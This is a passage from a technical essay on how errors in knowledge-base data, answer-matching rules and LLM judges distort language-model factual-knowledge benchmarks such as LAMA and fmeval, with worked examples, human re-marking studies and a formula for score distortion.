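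If all of LAMA came from AllEnt, roughly one matched sentence in eight would not state the fact it was matched to. This would hardly change BERT's score, because LAMA builds its prompts from the triple and the template. For example, whether France borders Spain is a fair question even if the matched sentence doesn't say so.

The comparison between BERT-large and the triple-extraction program that narrowly outscored it is more vulnerable to bad alignments. The program had to find the facts in the aligned sentences. It can't be expected to extract a border from a sentence that doesn't mention one, so bad alignments would have lowered its score and made BERT-large look better by comparison. They would also weaken the assumption that a model trained on Wikipedia has read every fact in the test.

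The alignment between sentences and triples matters more to anyone who uses the original sentences as prompts. Hugging Face's version of LAMA includes these sentences with the answer blanked out. In the sample record, the blank stands for the country whose president is a co-prince of Andorra, but the triple states a different fact.

### When the template changes the fact

The same record has the template "[X] is a legal term in [Y]". Wikidata's description of the relation covers institutions, laws and public offices that have power over a territory, so the wording suits some laws but not a president. A model could still guess France from the word "French" in the subject's name. LAMA has one template per relation, so every fact in this relation gets the same odd wording.

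A distorted template can also raise the score. For the relation that states what kind of thing a subject is, Cao and colleagues report a score of 30.2 percent for the handwritten "x is a y" and 52.6 percent for "x is a small y". The word "small" adds a claim that is not in the triple and would be wrong for many subjects. They attribute the gain, as with the other odd prompts they list, to a better fit with LAMA's common answers. A template's score is therefore poor evidence of how faithfully it expresses the relation.

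### How often Wikidata is wrong

There seems to be no recent estimate of the share of Wikidata's statements that are false. A person has to consult outside sources to check whether a statement is true, so most audits look for violations that a program can find within the data.

Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, searched for entries that belong to two classes that cannot share members. They write that Wikidata contains many incorrect statements and contradictions. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, confirmed classification errors and overly general subclass links in specific domains. Such errors can affect LAMA directly, since "subclass of" is one of its relations.

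Another check looks for missing qualifiers. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) cites a study by Santos and colleagues of statements that give several values for the same subject and relation. In 0.24 percent of cases, or over a million statements, a qualifier required by Wikidata's rules was missing. A statement can still be true without its qualifier, as when a list of a city's mayors gives no dates but names the right people. These statements are therefore candidates for checking, and 0.24 percent is not an error rate.

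A newer audit of DBpedia, *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (Andrade, Mille and colleagues, 2026), checked about 600,000 triples to see whether the subject and object were of the type that the property expects. It shows that a triple can break a type rule and still be true. On average, 14 percent of triples broke a type rule for 1,000 important topics, 20 percent for a longer list of about 10,000, and 14 percent for 1,000 random entries.

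The check catches obvious errors, such as a triple that gives Baghdad as the occupation of the physician Ibn al-Tilmidh. But it also rejects the true triple that places Parker Dam on the Colorado River, because DBpedia's type for the dam doesn't match the type the property requires. It accepts Baghdad as Ibn al-Tilmidh's birthplace only because he is a person and Baghdad is a city, so it would accept any other city too. The 14 to 20 percent figure could therefore be far above or below the share of false triples, and it describes a different knowledge base from the one behind T-REx.

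Vandalism also produces false statements. In the best-known case, described in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025), iPhone users who asked for Bulgaria's national anthem in 2017 got the pop song "Despacito" because someone had changed the country's Wikidata entry. Wikidata receives about ten edits per second, too many for volunteers to check by hand, so they use a program called ORES that ranks edits by risk. To catch 99 percent of the vandalism in a test set, they would have to review 55 percent of the edits with ORES, and 29 percent with the program that Trokhymovych and colleagues built. These figures measure the work of finding vandalism, not how much of it remains in a given snapshot, which depends on how quickly editors undo it.

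T-REx probably contains little vandalism of this sort. The pipeline keeps only triples it can match to a Wikipedia abstract, and an abstract on Bulgaria is unlikely to mention "Despacito". This removes many errors that exist only in Wikidata. Errors that also appear in Wikipedia get through, and they are common enough to matter because Wikidata imports a substantial amount of its content from Wikipedia, as Zhao and Takeda note.

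### Contradictions within Wikipedia

When two Wikipedia articles contradict each other, at least one of them is usually wrong, and a researcher can find the conflict without checking outside sources. In *Identifying Duplicate and Contradictory Information in Wikipedia*, Weissman, Ayhan and colleagues (2014) used a program to group nearly identical sentences in a July 2013 copy of the English edition. They classified 2,094 of the groups by hand, and 5.8 percent contained contradictory facts. For example, Bulgaria's population at the time of the Balkan Wars was 7 million in one article and 4.5 million in another. Contradictions often arose because someone had copied a sentence between articles and a later editor had updated only one of the copies.

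That method finds contradictions only between sentences with almost the same wording. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues looked for conflicts across a full copy of Wikipedia from 1 November 2024. Their system, CLAIRE, takes a single fact, searches Wikipedia repeatedly for passages that might contradict it, and scores how likely a contradiction is. It can also look up whether two similar names refer to the same person. People then check the possible contradictions it flags.

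CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts as possible contradictions, and people confirmed that 23 of them contradicted something else in Wikipedia. That is 3.3 percent of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99 percent confidence. Applied to all of English Wikipedia, that range would mean between 38 and 122 million contradictory facts.

Semnani and colleagues call this a lower bound because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. It may miss many, since it scored 75.1 on a separate test set, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

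The share of false facts could be higher or lower than 3.3 percent. When two statements conflict, the one in the sample may be the true one, so some of the 23 facts are probably correct. The method also can't detect a false statement that appears only once, or one that every article repeats.

The study also gives rates by subject area, from 5.6 percent for mathematics to 17.7 percent for history. These can't be compared with the overall rate of 3.3 percent, because the appendix describes them as rates of "potentially inconsistent" claims and doesn't give the number of facts behind each one. Even mathematics, which the paper presents as one of the more reliable subjects, is above the overall rate. If the subject rates count everything CLAIRE flagged, they are about twice as high as they should be, because people confirmed only about half of the flags.

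Two existing benchmarks inherit these conflicts. In AmbigQA, whose makers tried to give each question a single answer, 4.0 percent of the examples contradict something elsewhere in the same copy of Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims for testing fact-checking programs, 7.3 percent of the claims labeled as supported do so. One of these claims involves François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table in another article dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. A program could call the same claim supported or refuted, depending on which article it found first.

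Semnani and colleagues built WikiCollide, a set of 955 facts, to study the types of contradiction. Of these facts, 331 conflict with another passage. Numbers account for 54.7 percent of the conflicts, and in almost half of those the two values differ by one. Logical contradictions make up 17.5 percent and differing definitions 10.6 percent. The rest involve time, names, categories and locations. The set isn't a random sample, because it covers only prominent articles and a language model had first filtered out facts that seemed consistent.

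Contradictions are probably rarer in LAMA than in Wikipedia as a whole. Petroni and colleagues print examples for 23 relations, and none of these has a number or a date as its answer. Many of LAMA's answers are countries, cities, languages or professions, which can't be off by one as a year or a count can. Contradictions should affect benchmarks more when the answers are years or quantities.

### Facts with more than one documented answer

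Some contradictions have no clear resolution. The Egyptian sentence in the opening table comes from a seal impression in the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and one Wikipedia article dates it to either the 28th or the 27th century BC. A benchmark with only one reference answer would mark a model wrong for giving the other estimate.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested whether language models know both sides of such disagreements. They searched web pages that standard quality filters would discard, because these pages contain many little-known facts. One language model compared related pages to find conflicts, a second wrote questions about them, and a third searched the web for independent support for each answer. People then reviewed the results. The benchmark, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions, each with at least two documented answers.

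Of the 32 models tested, Kimi K3 did best, giving all the documented answers to 52.4 percent of the questions. For another 45.3 percent, it gave some but not all of them and added nothing wrong. It failed completely on 2.4 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had similar results. A benchmark that stores one answer per question could mark many of these partial answers right or wrong, depending on which documented answer its makers had found.

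Which account a model gives may depend on how many documents support each one. Pan and colleagues counted the supporting documents in one web corpus. Models were more likely to give an incomplete answer when more documents supported the more common account, and more likely to give both accounts when the less common one had more support. These are correlations, and developers generally don't disclose their models' training data, but the results are consistent with models learning the version that appears most often in that data.

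Storing both answers would keep a benchmark from rejecting correct responses, but a documented answer can still be wrong. One question in Pan and colleagues' benchmark is about Mother Teresa's birth date, and the accepted answers are 26 and 27 August 1910. She was baptized on the 27th, which is probably where the later date comes from. If so, the benchmark treats a mistake as a second account, and a model has to repeat the mistake to get full marks. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts may reflect errors in the sources.

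### Credit for repeating an error

A model can also gain from an error when the benchmark stores only one answer. The Wikipedia article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives the age of his colleague Lúcio Costa in 1936 as 29. Costa's own article gives his birth date as 27 February 1902, so he turned 34 that year. If a benchmark used the sentence from Niemeyer's article as a question, with 29 as the stored answer, a model that had memorized the sentence would be marked correct, while one that calculated 34 from Costa's birth date would be marked wrong.

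Errors in T-REx favor models trained on Wikipedia. A false triple enters the dataset only if a Wikipedia abstract mentions both its subject and its object, and the abstract will often state the same error. BERT's training text included English Wikipedia, so BERT was probably trained on many of the mistakes that LAMA tested it on. Newer models are trained on much more besides Wikipedia, but Pan and colleagues note that training mixes often repeat Wikipedia several times. Other websites also copy from it, which can make Wikipedia's version of a fact the most common one.

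The size of the effect depends on how models answer the affected questions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions with a false reference answer. On those questions, let $\rho$ be the share for which the model repeats the stored error and $\tau$ the share for which it gives the true answer. Correcting the reference answers would remove the marks for repeated errors and add marks for true answers, so the original score is too high by

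$$\varepsilon(\rho - \tau).$$

Suppose 2 percent of the reference answers are false. A model that repeats 80 percent of these errors and gets 10 percent of the facts right scores 1.4 points too high. A better-informed model that repeats 20 percent of the errors and gets 70 percent of the facts right scores 1 point too low. The benchmark therefore understates the gap between the two models by 2.4 points, an error large enough to reverse a close ranking. For a single model, the distortion cannot exceed $\varepsilon$, the share of reference answers that are false. This is small compared with the effects of guessing on LAMA, unless Wikidata is much less accurate than reported.

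A repeated error could deserve credit when researchers use LAMA to study what a model retained from its training text. Repeating Wikipedia's mistake about Costa is good evidence that the model retained text from the article, and better evidence than a correct answer, which it could have learned from many other sources or worked out. But when an engineer runs fmeval to choose a model for customers, those who ask for Costa's age will want the right number, and the model that gives it would score lower.

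## Comparing outputs with reference answers

Even when a stored answer is true, current and complete, a program still has to recognize it in the model's output. The model may use another spelling, name a city where the benchmark lists the country, or put the answer in the middle of a long sentence. Scoring rules treat these cases differently, so the same output can score 1 under one rule and 0 under another.

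### The scoring rules

Let $y$ be the model's output, $a$ a reference answer, and $n(x)$ the text $x$ after a program has removed articles and punctuation.

- **Single-token ranking** is LAMA's P@1, which requires $a = \arg\max_{v \in V} p(v \mid \text{prompt})$ for the vocabulary $V$. This vocabulary is case-sensitive, so "Pope" and "pope" are different tokens.
- **Exact match** gives a 1 if $y = a$, character for character.
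- **Quasi-exact match**, which fmeval takes from the HELM benchmark suite, gives a 1 if $n(y) = n(a)$.
- **Word-level precision, recall and F1** give partial credit for shared words. With $W(x)$ as the words in $n(x)$,

$$P = \frac{|W(y) \cap W(a)|}{|W(y)|}, \qquad R = \frac{|W(y) \cap W(a)|}{|W(a)|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

- **Containment match** gives a 1 if the lower-cased reference answer appears anywhere in the lower-cased output.

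If a question has several reference answers, an output only has to match one of them, and its F1 score is the highest it gets against any of them. fmeval uses containment match for T-REx. For its question-answering datasets, it uses exact match, quasi-exact match and the word-level scores.

The table applies the rules to six possible continuations of "Berlin is the capital of", where the reference answer is "Germany". Single-token ranking evaluates only the first token, so its column shows whether that token is the reference answer.

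| Output | True? | First token | Exact | Quasi-exact | Precision | Recall | F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany. | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany, and is also its most populous city | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.22 | 1 |
| the Federal Republic of Germany | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Deutschland | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
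| Poland, not Germany | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

The true answer "Deutschland" fails every test. "Poland, not Germany" passes containment match even though it is false, and it has a higher F1 than three of the true answers, in two cases only because it is shorter.

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* that F1 does not measure how correct an answer is. An answer with an F1 of 0.6 is not twice as correct as one with 0.3. In one of their examples, the output "P is not equal to NP" gets an F1 of 0.84 against the reference answer "NP is not equal to co-NP", although the two are different claims about computational complexity. In another, the output "0.5–1.4 m" gets an F1 of 0 because the reference answer gives the same lengths in centimeters.

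These scores also depend on small details of the program. Schwöbel and colleagues illustrate fmeval's rules with a question about where the world's largest ice sheet is. The reference answer is "Antarctic" and the output is "the Antarctic", for which they report a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 2/3. The example seems to count "the" as a wrong word, but their definition says that the program removes articles first, which would make both scores 1.

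In their question about the imperial palace in Tokyo, the reference answer is "the Imperial Family". The valid answer "the Emperor of Japan" shares no words with it after normalization, so it scores 0 even under the rules that give partial credit. Another valid answer they mention, "the Emperor and their family", shares one word and has an F1 of 1/3. The wrong answer "Nobody from the Imperial Family" would have an F1 of 2/3 and would pass containment match. Containment match doesn't remove articles, so "Imperial Family" would fail because it lacks "the".

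### Spelling, plurals and places in LAMA

Some of the BERT-large answers that Petroni and colleagues print fail because of their form:

| Prompt | Reference answer | BERT-large's answers, with approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| English bulldog is a subclass of ... | dog | dogs (74%), breeds (11%), dog (9%) |
| Gordon Scholes is a member of the ... political party | Labor | Labour (27%), Conservative (20%), Green (9%), Liberal (6%), Labor (6%) |
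| The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ... | Philippines | Manila (4%), Philippines (3%) |
| Pope Clement VII has the position of ... | pope | cardinal (9%), Pope (8%), pope (7%) |

The first rejection is plainly unfair, since BERT-large's answer about the bulldog is wrong only in being plural. The second is less clear, because Scholes was an Australian politician and the Australian party spells its name "Labor". "Labour" could be a spelling variant, but it could also mean that BERT-large misidentified him as a British politician, which its second-ranked answer, "Conservative", would fit. A program that treats the two spellings as equal would mark the answer correct in either case.

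"Manila" is at a different level of detail from the reference answer. The template doesn't specify whether the answer should be a city or a country, or even a place, as BERT-large's next two choices, "February" and "December", show.

For Clement VII, by contrast, ignoring capital letters when checking the top answer would not help, because BERT-large ranks "cardinal" first. The model divides its probability between "Pope" and "pope", which together have about 16 percent, well ahead of "cardinal". Merging the two spellings before ranking would therefore correct the answer.

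Petroni and colleagues picked their examples at random, so the examples give a rough idea of how common these cases are. BERT-large's first choice is marked wrong in 15 of the 23 T-REx examples. In three of those 15 (the bulldog, Scholes and Sharon Cuneta), the form or granularity of the answer may be the only problem. Three is too few to estimate a rate, but enough to show that such cases aren't rare.

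Containment match would fix only some of these mismatches. It accepts "dogs" because the word contains "dog", and it ignores the capital in "Pope". It still rejects "Labour", which doesn't contain the string "labor", and it rejects "Manila" unless the model adds "Philippines".

### False answers that containment match accepts

Containment match suits models that write whole sentences, because a correct answer still counts if more text follows it. But the rule ignores what the sentence says about the reference answer. Baser and colleagues, who used an LLM judge in their November 2026 study of knowledge editing, gave the judge nine examples of how to mark difficult continuations. All nine would pass containment match, but the instructions tell the judge to reject four of them:

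| Prompt | Reference answer | Continuation | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genre played by Mose Allison is | jazz | Says that it is hard to define and "not jazz" | Negation |
| Johannes Bugenhagen speaks | German | Describes a press statement and mentions the German foreign minister | The word describes someone else |
| Niboshi was created in | Japan | Credits a group of Japanese artists in the early 1990s | Gives the nationality of the creators, not the place |
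| Dodge Monaco, created by | Dodge | Credits the team behind the original Dodge Viper | The word is part of another product's name |

These examples show that ordinary model output can lead to false acceptances. Baser and colleagues chose them because they are difficult, so four out of nine does not estimate the overall error rate.

A model can also list several candidates. If BERT-large's five guesses for Conti's birthplace were written as "He was born in Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan or Bologna", the sentence would score 1. For a model that always lists five candidates, containment match is roughly equivalent to P@5, even though the score looks like P@1.

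Place names create two more problems. The first is that two places can share a name. If the reference answer for a city is the country Georgia and the model places it in "the United States, in the state of Georgia", the answer is false but still contains the right word. The second is that one name can appear inside another. "Nigeria" contains "Niger", "Somalia" contains "Mali", and "Romania" contains "Oman", so a model that names the wrong country can still be marked correct. Requiring the match to begin and end at a word boundary would fix the second problem, but it would also reject "dogs" for "dog".

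Repeating the question can also be enough when the subject's name contains the answer. A model that responds to a prompt about the Fiat Multipla with "The Fiat Multipla is a car made by Renault" would score 1 because its output includes "Fiat". Models trained for conversation often restate the question this way, which BERT could not do when filling a single gap.

All of these errors become more likely as outputs get longer. Schwöbel and colleagues, who developed fmeval, saw a related effect when they compared seven models on question answering. Three models had high word-level recall but scored much lower on the other measures. After reading those models' outputs, the developers concluded that a person would probably reject many of them. They noticed the problem only because they had several scores to compare. Like recall, containment match doesn't penalize length, and it is the only score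 fmeval reports for factual knowledge, so the same problem could go unnoticed there.

### What people found when they re-marked answers

Researchers in question answering have measured false rejections by having people check answers that a program had graded. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which systems answered questions that people had typed into Google. Each question had up to five reference answers, and the official score was exact match after minor normalization. Three raters then judged each prediction from eight systems as definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect.

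The raters found 13 percent of the rejected predictions definitely correct and another 17 percent possibly correct. Counting only definite cases, human marking raised the eight systems' scores by an average equal to about 18 percent of the rejected predictions, which is more than the raters' 13 percent. Counting an answer only once when several systems gave it could explain the difference.

Human marking changed the winner in two of the contest's tracks, where the leads under exact match had been small. In the track without a size limit, Microsoft's system led Facebook's by 54.00 to 53.89 percent under exact match, but Facebook's led by 67.38 to 65.80 under human marking. In the track for systems smaller than 500 megabytes, a system from University College London and Facebook led one from the Korean company Naver by 33.44 to 32.06 under exact match, but Naver's led by 42.23 to 39.40 under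 human marking. Min and colleagues examined 50 questions where exact match had rejected a definitely correct answer. In 60 percent, the answer meant the same as the reference, as with "about 930 BCE" and "around 930 BCE". Ambiguous references to people or events accounted for 20 percent, differences in level of detail for 14 percent and a wrong reference answer for 2 percent.

In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) added aliases (alternative names) from existing data to the reference answers. If the reference answer was "Sun Life Stadium", their program also accepted "Joe Robbie Stadium" and the stadium's other former names. The average number of accepted answers per question rose from 1 to 14 on the trivia set TriviaQA, from 1.7 to 13 on Natural Questions, and from 1 to 5.6 on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD. Exact-match scores rose by 4.8, 1.5 and 0.7 points respectively.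 The gain was largest on TriviaQA, where 93 percent of the answers are names of people, places or other entities.

Adding enough aliases to a list will raise any score, so Si and colleagues checked 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset. They judged all 50 correct on TriviaQA, 48 on Natural Questions and 47 on SQuAD. Aliases are less reliable when the question is about a name. Si and colleagues caution that for a question asking for the nickname of the football club Everton, the reference answer is "the people's club", but the alias list also includes "Everton F.C."

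Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 human ratings of SQuAD answers that didn't match the reference. Raters counted an answer as equivalent if it contained at least the same relevant information as the reference and nothing misleading, so it could be more informative than the reference but not vaguer. They judged the answer equivalent in 55 percent of the pairs. The three systems in the study ranked in the same order under exact match and human marking, but the gap between the top two shrank from 1.16 points under exact match to 0.09 under human marking, which is within the margin of error.

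The largest changes came with models that write free text. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, collected 1,490 different answers from 12 models to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Two of the researchers marked each answer without knowing which model had written it, and they could search the web. A third person settled the 13.6 percent of cases where they disagreed. Exact match had rejected 493 answers that people accepted.

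InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored 12.6 percent under exact match and 71.4 percent under human marking. When it was first given 64 worked examples showing how short an answer should be, it scored 33.9 percent under exact match and 75.8 percent under human marking, which moved it from second-to-last place to first. Exact match therefore made the examples appear to add 21 points to the model's knowledge, but the gain was only about 4 points under human marking.

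The scores before and after human marking also show, for each system, how many of its rejected answers were right:

| Study | Data | Rejected answers that were right | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Google questions, 8 systems | 8 to 29%, by system | Two close leads reversed |
| Bulian and colleagues | SQuAD, 3 systems | 41 to 71% | None, but the top two nearly tie |
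| Kamalloo and colleagues | 301 Google questions, 12 models | 24 to 67% | InstructGPT rises to first place |

In the first two studies, the weakest system has the lowest share of rejected answers that are actually correct, and the stronger systems have much higher shares. This makes sense because most of a weak system's rejected answers really are wrong. As a model improves, it makes fewer real errors, but the marking errors remain. The same should hold for the leading models of 2026 on easy facts like those in T-REx, where marking errors could account for a large part of the remaining gap to 100 percent.

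### Which of these findings apply to one-word facts

The percentages don't transfer to T-REx. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted their 493 cases by cause, and several of the causes occur only with longer answers than T-REx's. In 11.4 percent of cases, the model gave slightly more or less of a phrase than the reference, such as "citizens" for "ordinary citizens". In another 10.1 percent, the exact reference answer appeared inside an explanation. Containment match accepts answers inside explanations, and it accepts the phrase variants if the output is longer than the reference. Much of InstructGPT's 59-point gain probably comes from such cases, so it would have been smaller under fmeval's rule.

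More flexible matching also ranked the models more as human marking did. Kamalloo and colleagues ran a second test on 444 older questions whose reference answers are patterns that allow for variations in wording. Human marking raised the scores by 9.9 points on average, compared with 24 points in the first test, and changed only the order of the two InstructGPT versions.

Other causes affect one-word facts as much as sentences. Questions with several true answers, which also occur in LAMA, made up 20.6 percent of the cases. Differences in granularity made up 15.0 percent, ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers together 14 percent, and alternative names for the same entity 9.3 percent.

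Baser and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because their facts are single triples with short answers. Before any editing, Llama 3 8B scored almost 24 points higher with their LLM judge than under their strict rule, which requires the continuation to begin with the reference answer. Two older models also scored higher with the judge, GPT-J with 33.0 percent against 19.5 and GPT2-XL with 21.7 against 14.6. If the judge was right, the strict rule missed at least about a third of GPT2-XL's correct answers and 45 percent of Llama 3's.

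Schwöbel and colleagues reply that most questions in their question-answering datasets have unambiguous answers. This is fair for BoolQ, where every answer is yes or no, but Min and colleagues' results suggest otherwise for Natural Questions, another of the datasets. Min and colleagues collected new questions in the same way as Natural Questions, and only 51.5 percent met their definition of unambiguous. The definition was somewhat strict, since it also required at least three of the five original annotators to have found a short answer.

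An unambiguous answer can also have several names. Si and colleagues found that Natural Questions stored only "Timothy Donald Cook" as the answer to who runs Apple, so "Tim Cook" counted as wrong. Adding aliases helped most with names of people and places.

Containment match works better for some of fmeval's 15 T-REx categories than for others. Countries and official languages usually have one common English name, but founders, directors, authors and owners are people and companies, which often go by shorter names. Containment match requires the full stored name, so it accepts "the British author J. R. R. Tolkien" but rejects "Tolkien". Adding Wikidata's aliases to the reference answers would be an easy way to reduce such errors, although short aliases would also make accidental matches more common.

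### Language models as judges

A person can tell that "Labour" might be a spelling of "Labor" and that "not jazz" is a denial. Researchers have tried training models to make similar judgments at lower cost. Bulian and colleagues trained a version of BERT on their human ratings. It agreed with raters on about 90 percent of new cases, compared with 83 percent for F1 with a well-chosen threshold. Later researchers asked a large language model whether an answer was correct.

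Kamalloo and colleagues had InstructGPT and GPT-4 judge answers, using a short prompt that gave the question, the reference answer and the answer being judged. Of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected, InstructGPT rejected 149 and GPT-4 rejected 137. Both handled differences in wording and granularity well.

The models used as judges were weaker on long answers that contained invented details. When InstructGPT answered without examples in its prompt, people judged 86 of its answers wrong, and 47 of those contained unsupported claims. As a judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47 as correct, and GPT-4 accepted nine. InstructGPT's leniency led it to rank the version without examples first, whereas people preferred the version with examples.

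Judges have improved since 2023, and several newer papers compare them with people. Some report the percentage of answers on which the two agree. Others use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose a judge and a person give the same mark to a share $q$ of the answers, and would do so for a share $r$ if both marked at random with their usual proportions of right and wrong. Then

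$$\kappa = \frac{q - r}{1 - r}.$$

The correction matters when most answers are right. If a judge and a person each accept 90 percent of answers at random, they will still agree 82 percent of the time.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 LLM judges with human annotators on 1,994 items, each with three human annotations. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.801. By the paper's criteria, 27 of the judges reached a human level of agreement, including GPT-4.5 at 0.806 and GPT-4.1 at 0.792. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tested a judge on 500 individual facts and found it 92 percent accurate on short answers and 94 percent on long ones. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' memory, the judge matched human labels on 92.67 percent of 300 answers written by GPT-5.2.

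The choice of judge still matters. *DocScope* (2026), which tests answers about long documents, reports a kappa of 0.88 for Qwen3.6-Plus and between 0.77 and 0.79 for four other judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen's kappa dropped by 0.053 when it marked several answers at once. The human annotators reached only 0.61 on a related measure of agreement, so the ranking of the judges may partly reflect how the researchers settled disputed cases.

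Agreement figures combine false acceptances with false rejections, although the two move a score in opposite directions. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports them separately for GPT-4o's answers to legal questions:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3 percent of the answers. Nearly all its errors were rejections of correct answers, often ones less specific than the reference. It gave GPT-4o a score of 62.1 percent, almost ten points below the 72.0 percent people would have given it. The table implies a kappa of about 0.74 between the judge and people, compared with 0.88 between two people who marked the answers independently.

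T-REx answers should be easier to mark because they are shorter than most of these. The most comparable figure is the 92 percent accuracy for short answers, which still means about one answer in twelve is marked incorrectly.

Baser and colleagues do not report comparing their judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with human judges, but their results hint at its errors. In one experiment with GPT2-XL and a learned prefix, the strict rule accepted 40.6 percent of the continuations and the judge accepted 39.2 percent. The judge must therefore have rejected at least 1.4 percent of the continuations, about 14 of the 1,000, even though they began with the reference answer. Some of these rejections may be justified, because a continuation can name the right answer first and contradict it later.

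An LLM judge's decisions can be open to dispute even when its instructions are clear. Under its prompt, the judge should accept "a striker, but he's also a midfielder" when the reference is midfielder, and "a mixture of Spanish and Portuguese" when it is Spanish. A stricter examiner might treat both as hedging. The judge should also accept the Iranian Air Force as the producer of the Shahab-1 missile when the reference is Iran. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions depend on how one interprets the relation. Two papers that use LLM judges can therefore apply different standards, and readers can compare their scores only if both publish the full prompt.

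### A judge with a bad reference answer

LLM judges do little to correct for false, outdated or incomplete reference answers, because their usual task is to compare an output with the reference. Kamalloo and colleagues found that their judges did about as badly as exact match on ambiguous questions and questions with wrong reference answers. For example, the reference answer to a question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico is "K'iche'", the name of a Maya people, when it should be "Mestizos". If a model answers "Mestizos", a judge will correctly report that the answer differs from the reference, and the model will lose the mark.

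Baser and colleagues tell the judge in their prompt, "Do not independently fact-check the supplied ground truth." In one of their published examples, the question concerns the citizenship of the philosopher Edmund Husserl, and the reference answer is Germany. The model continued with "the Republic of Austria", and the judge marked it incorrect. But Husserl was born in 1859 in Moravia, then part of the Austrian Empire, so Austria is a defensible answer, although the model's wording is anachronistic and it also gave the wrong birthplace.

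There is good reason to instruct a judge not to overrule the reference answer. If it may do so, the score partly measures what the judge knows and can change when a different judge is used. A judge trained on much the same text as the model may also share its mistakes, and would then approve false answers that contradict a correct reference. *The Curious Case* lets its judge use its own knowledge to override a reference, but only sparingly. BeQu, a newer benchmark, has the judge check answers against documents instead.

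## How the errors combine in a score

Some faults lower a score and others raise it. These errors can cancel out, so a score can be nearly right by accident, and fixing only one kind of fault can make it less accurate. Two error rates are enough to calculate how far off a score is and when it ranks two models in the wrong order.

### Two error rates

Let $k$ be the share of questions that a model answers truly, $a$ the chance that the benchmark accepts a true answer, and $b$ the chance that it accepts a false one. The expected score is

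$$S = ka + (1-k)b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{S-b}{a-b}.$$

A faultless benchmark has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and its score equals $k$. The known faults change the two rates as follows:

| Fault | Effect on $a$ | Effect on $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Missing objects | Lowers it | None |
| Outdated reference answer | Lowers it if the model gives the current answer | Raises it if the model gives the old one |
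| False reference answer | Lowers it if the model gives the true answer | Raises it if the model repeats the error |
| Strict matching | Lowers it | Little or none |
| Loose matching | Raises it | Raises it |
| Skewed answers and revealing names | None | Raises it, if guesses count as errors |

The last row depends on what $k$ counts. BERT might guess only from Jean Marais's name that his native language is French. This true answer belongs in $k$ if $k$ is the share of true answers, but in $b$ if $k$ is the share of facts the model knows. People who check answers by hand can tell whether an answer is true but not whether the model guessed it, so they can only measure the share of true answers.

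Subtracting $k$ from the score gives the distortion:

$$S - k = (1-k)b - k(1-a).$$

The first term is the share of questions with a false acceptance, and the second is the share with a false rejection. If false reference answers are the only fault, the difference between the terms equals $\varepsilon(\rho - \tau)$ from the section on wrong facts. The two terms cancel when $k = b/(1-a+b)$. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same threshold for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The score is too high when $k$ is below this threshold and too low when $k$ is above it, so the same benchmark can go from overrating models to underrating them as they improve.

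### Shrunken gaps and reversed rankings

As an illustration, suppose that $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.05$ for two models, and that one answers 60 percent of the questions truly and the other 80 percent. Their scores are

$$0.60 \times 0.85 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.53, \qquad 0.80 \times 0.85 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.69.$$

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. When two models have the same error rates, the benchmark multiplies the gap between them by $a - b$, here 0.8, and leaves their order unchanged. I chose these rates for convenience, but they are plausible. The comparison of an LLM judge with people in *Beyond Case Law* implies an $a$ of 0.85 and a $b$ of 0.03.

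Now suppose the benchmark accepts true answers at different rates for two models. A newer model gives true answers to 80 percent of the questions, but the benchmark accepts only 75 percent of them. An older model gives true answers to 70 percent, and the benchmark accepts 90 percent of those. With $b = 0.05$ for both, the newer model scores 0.61 and the older one 0.645. The newer model therefore scores 3.5 percentage points lower, even though its rate of true answers is 10 points higher.

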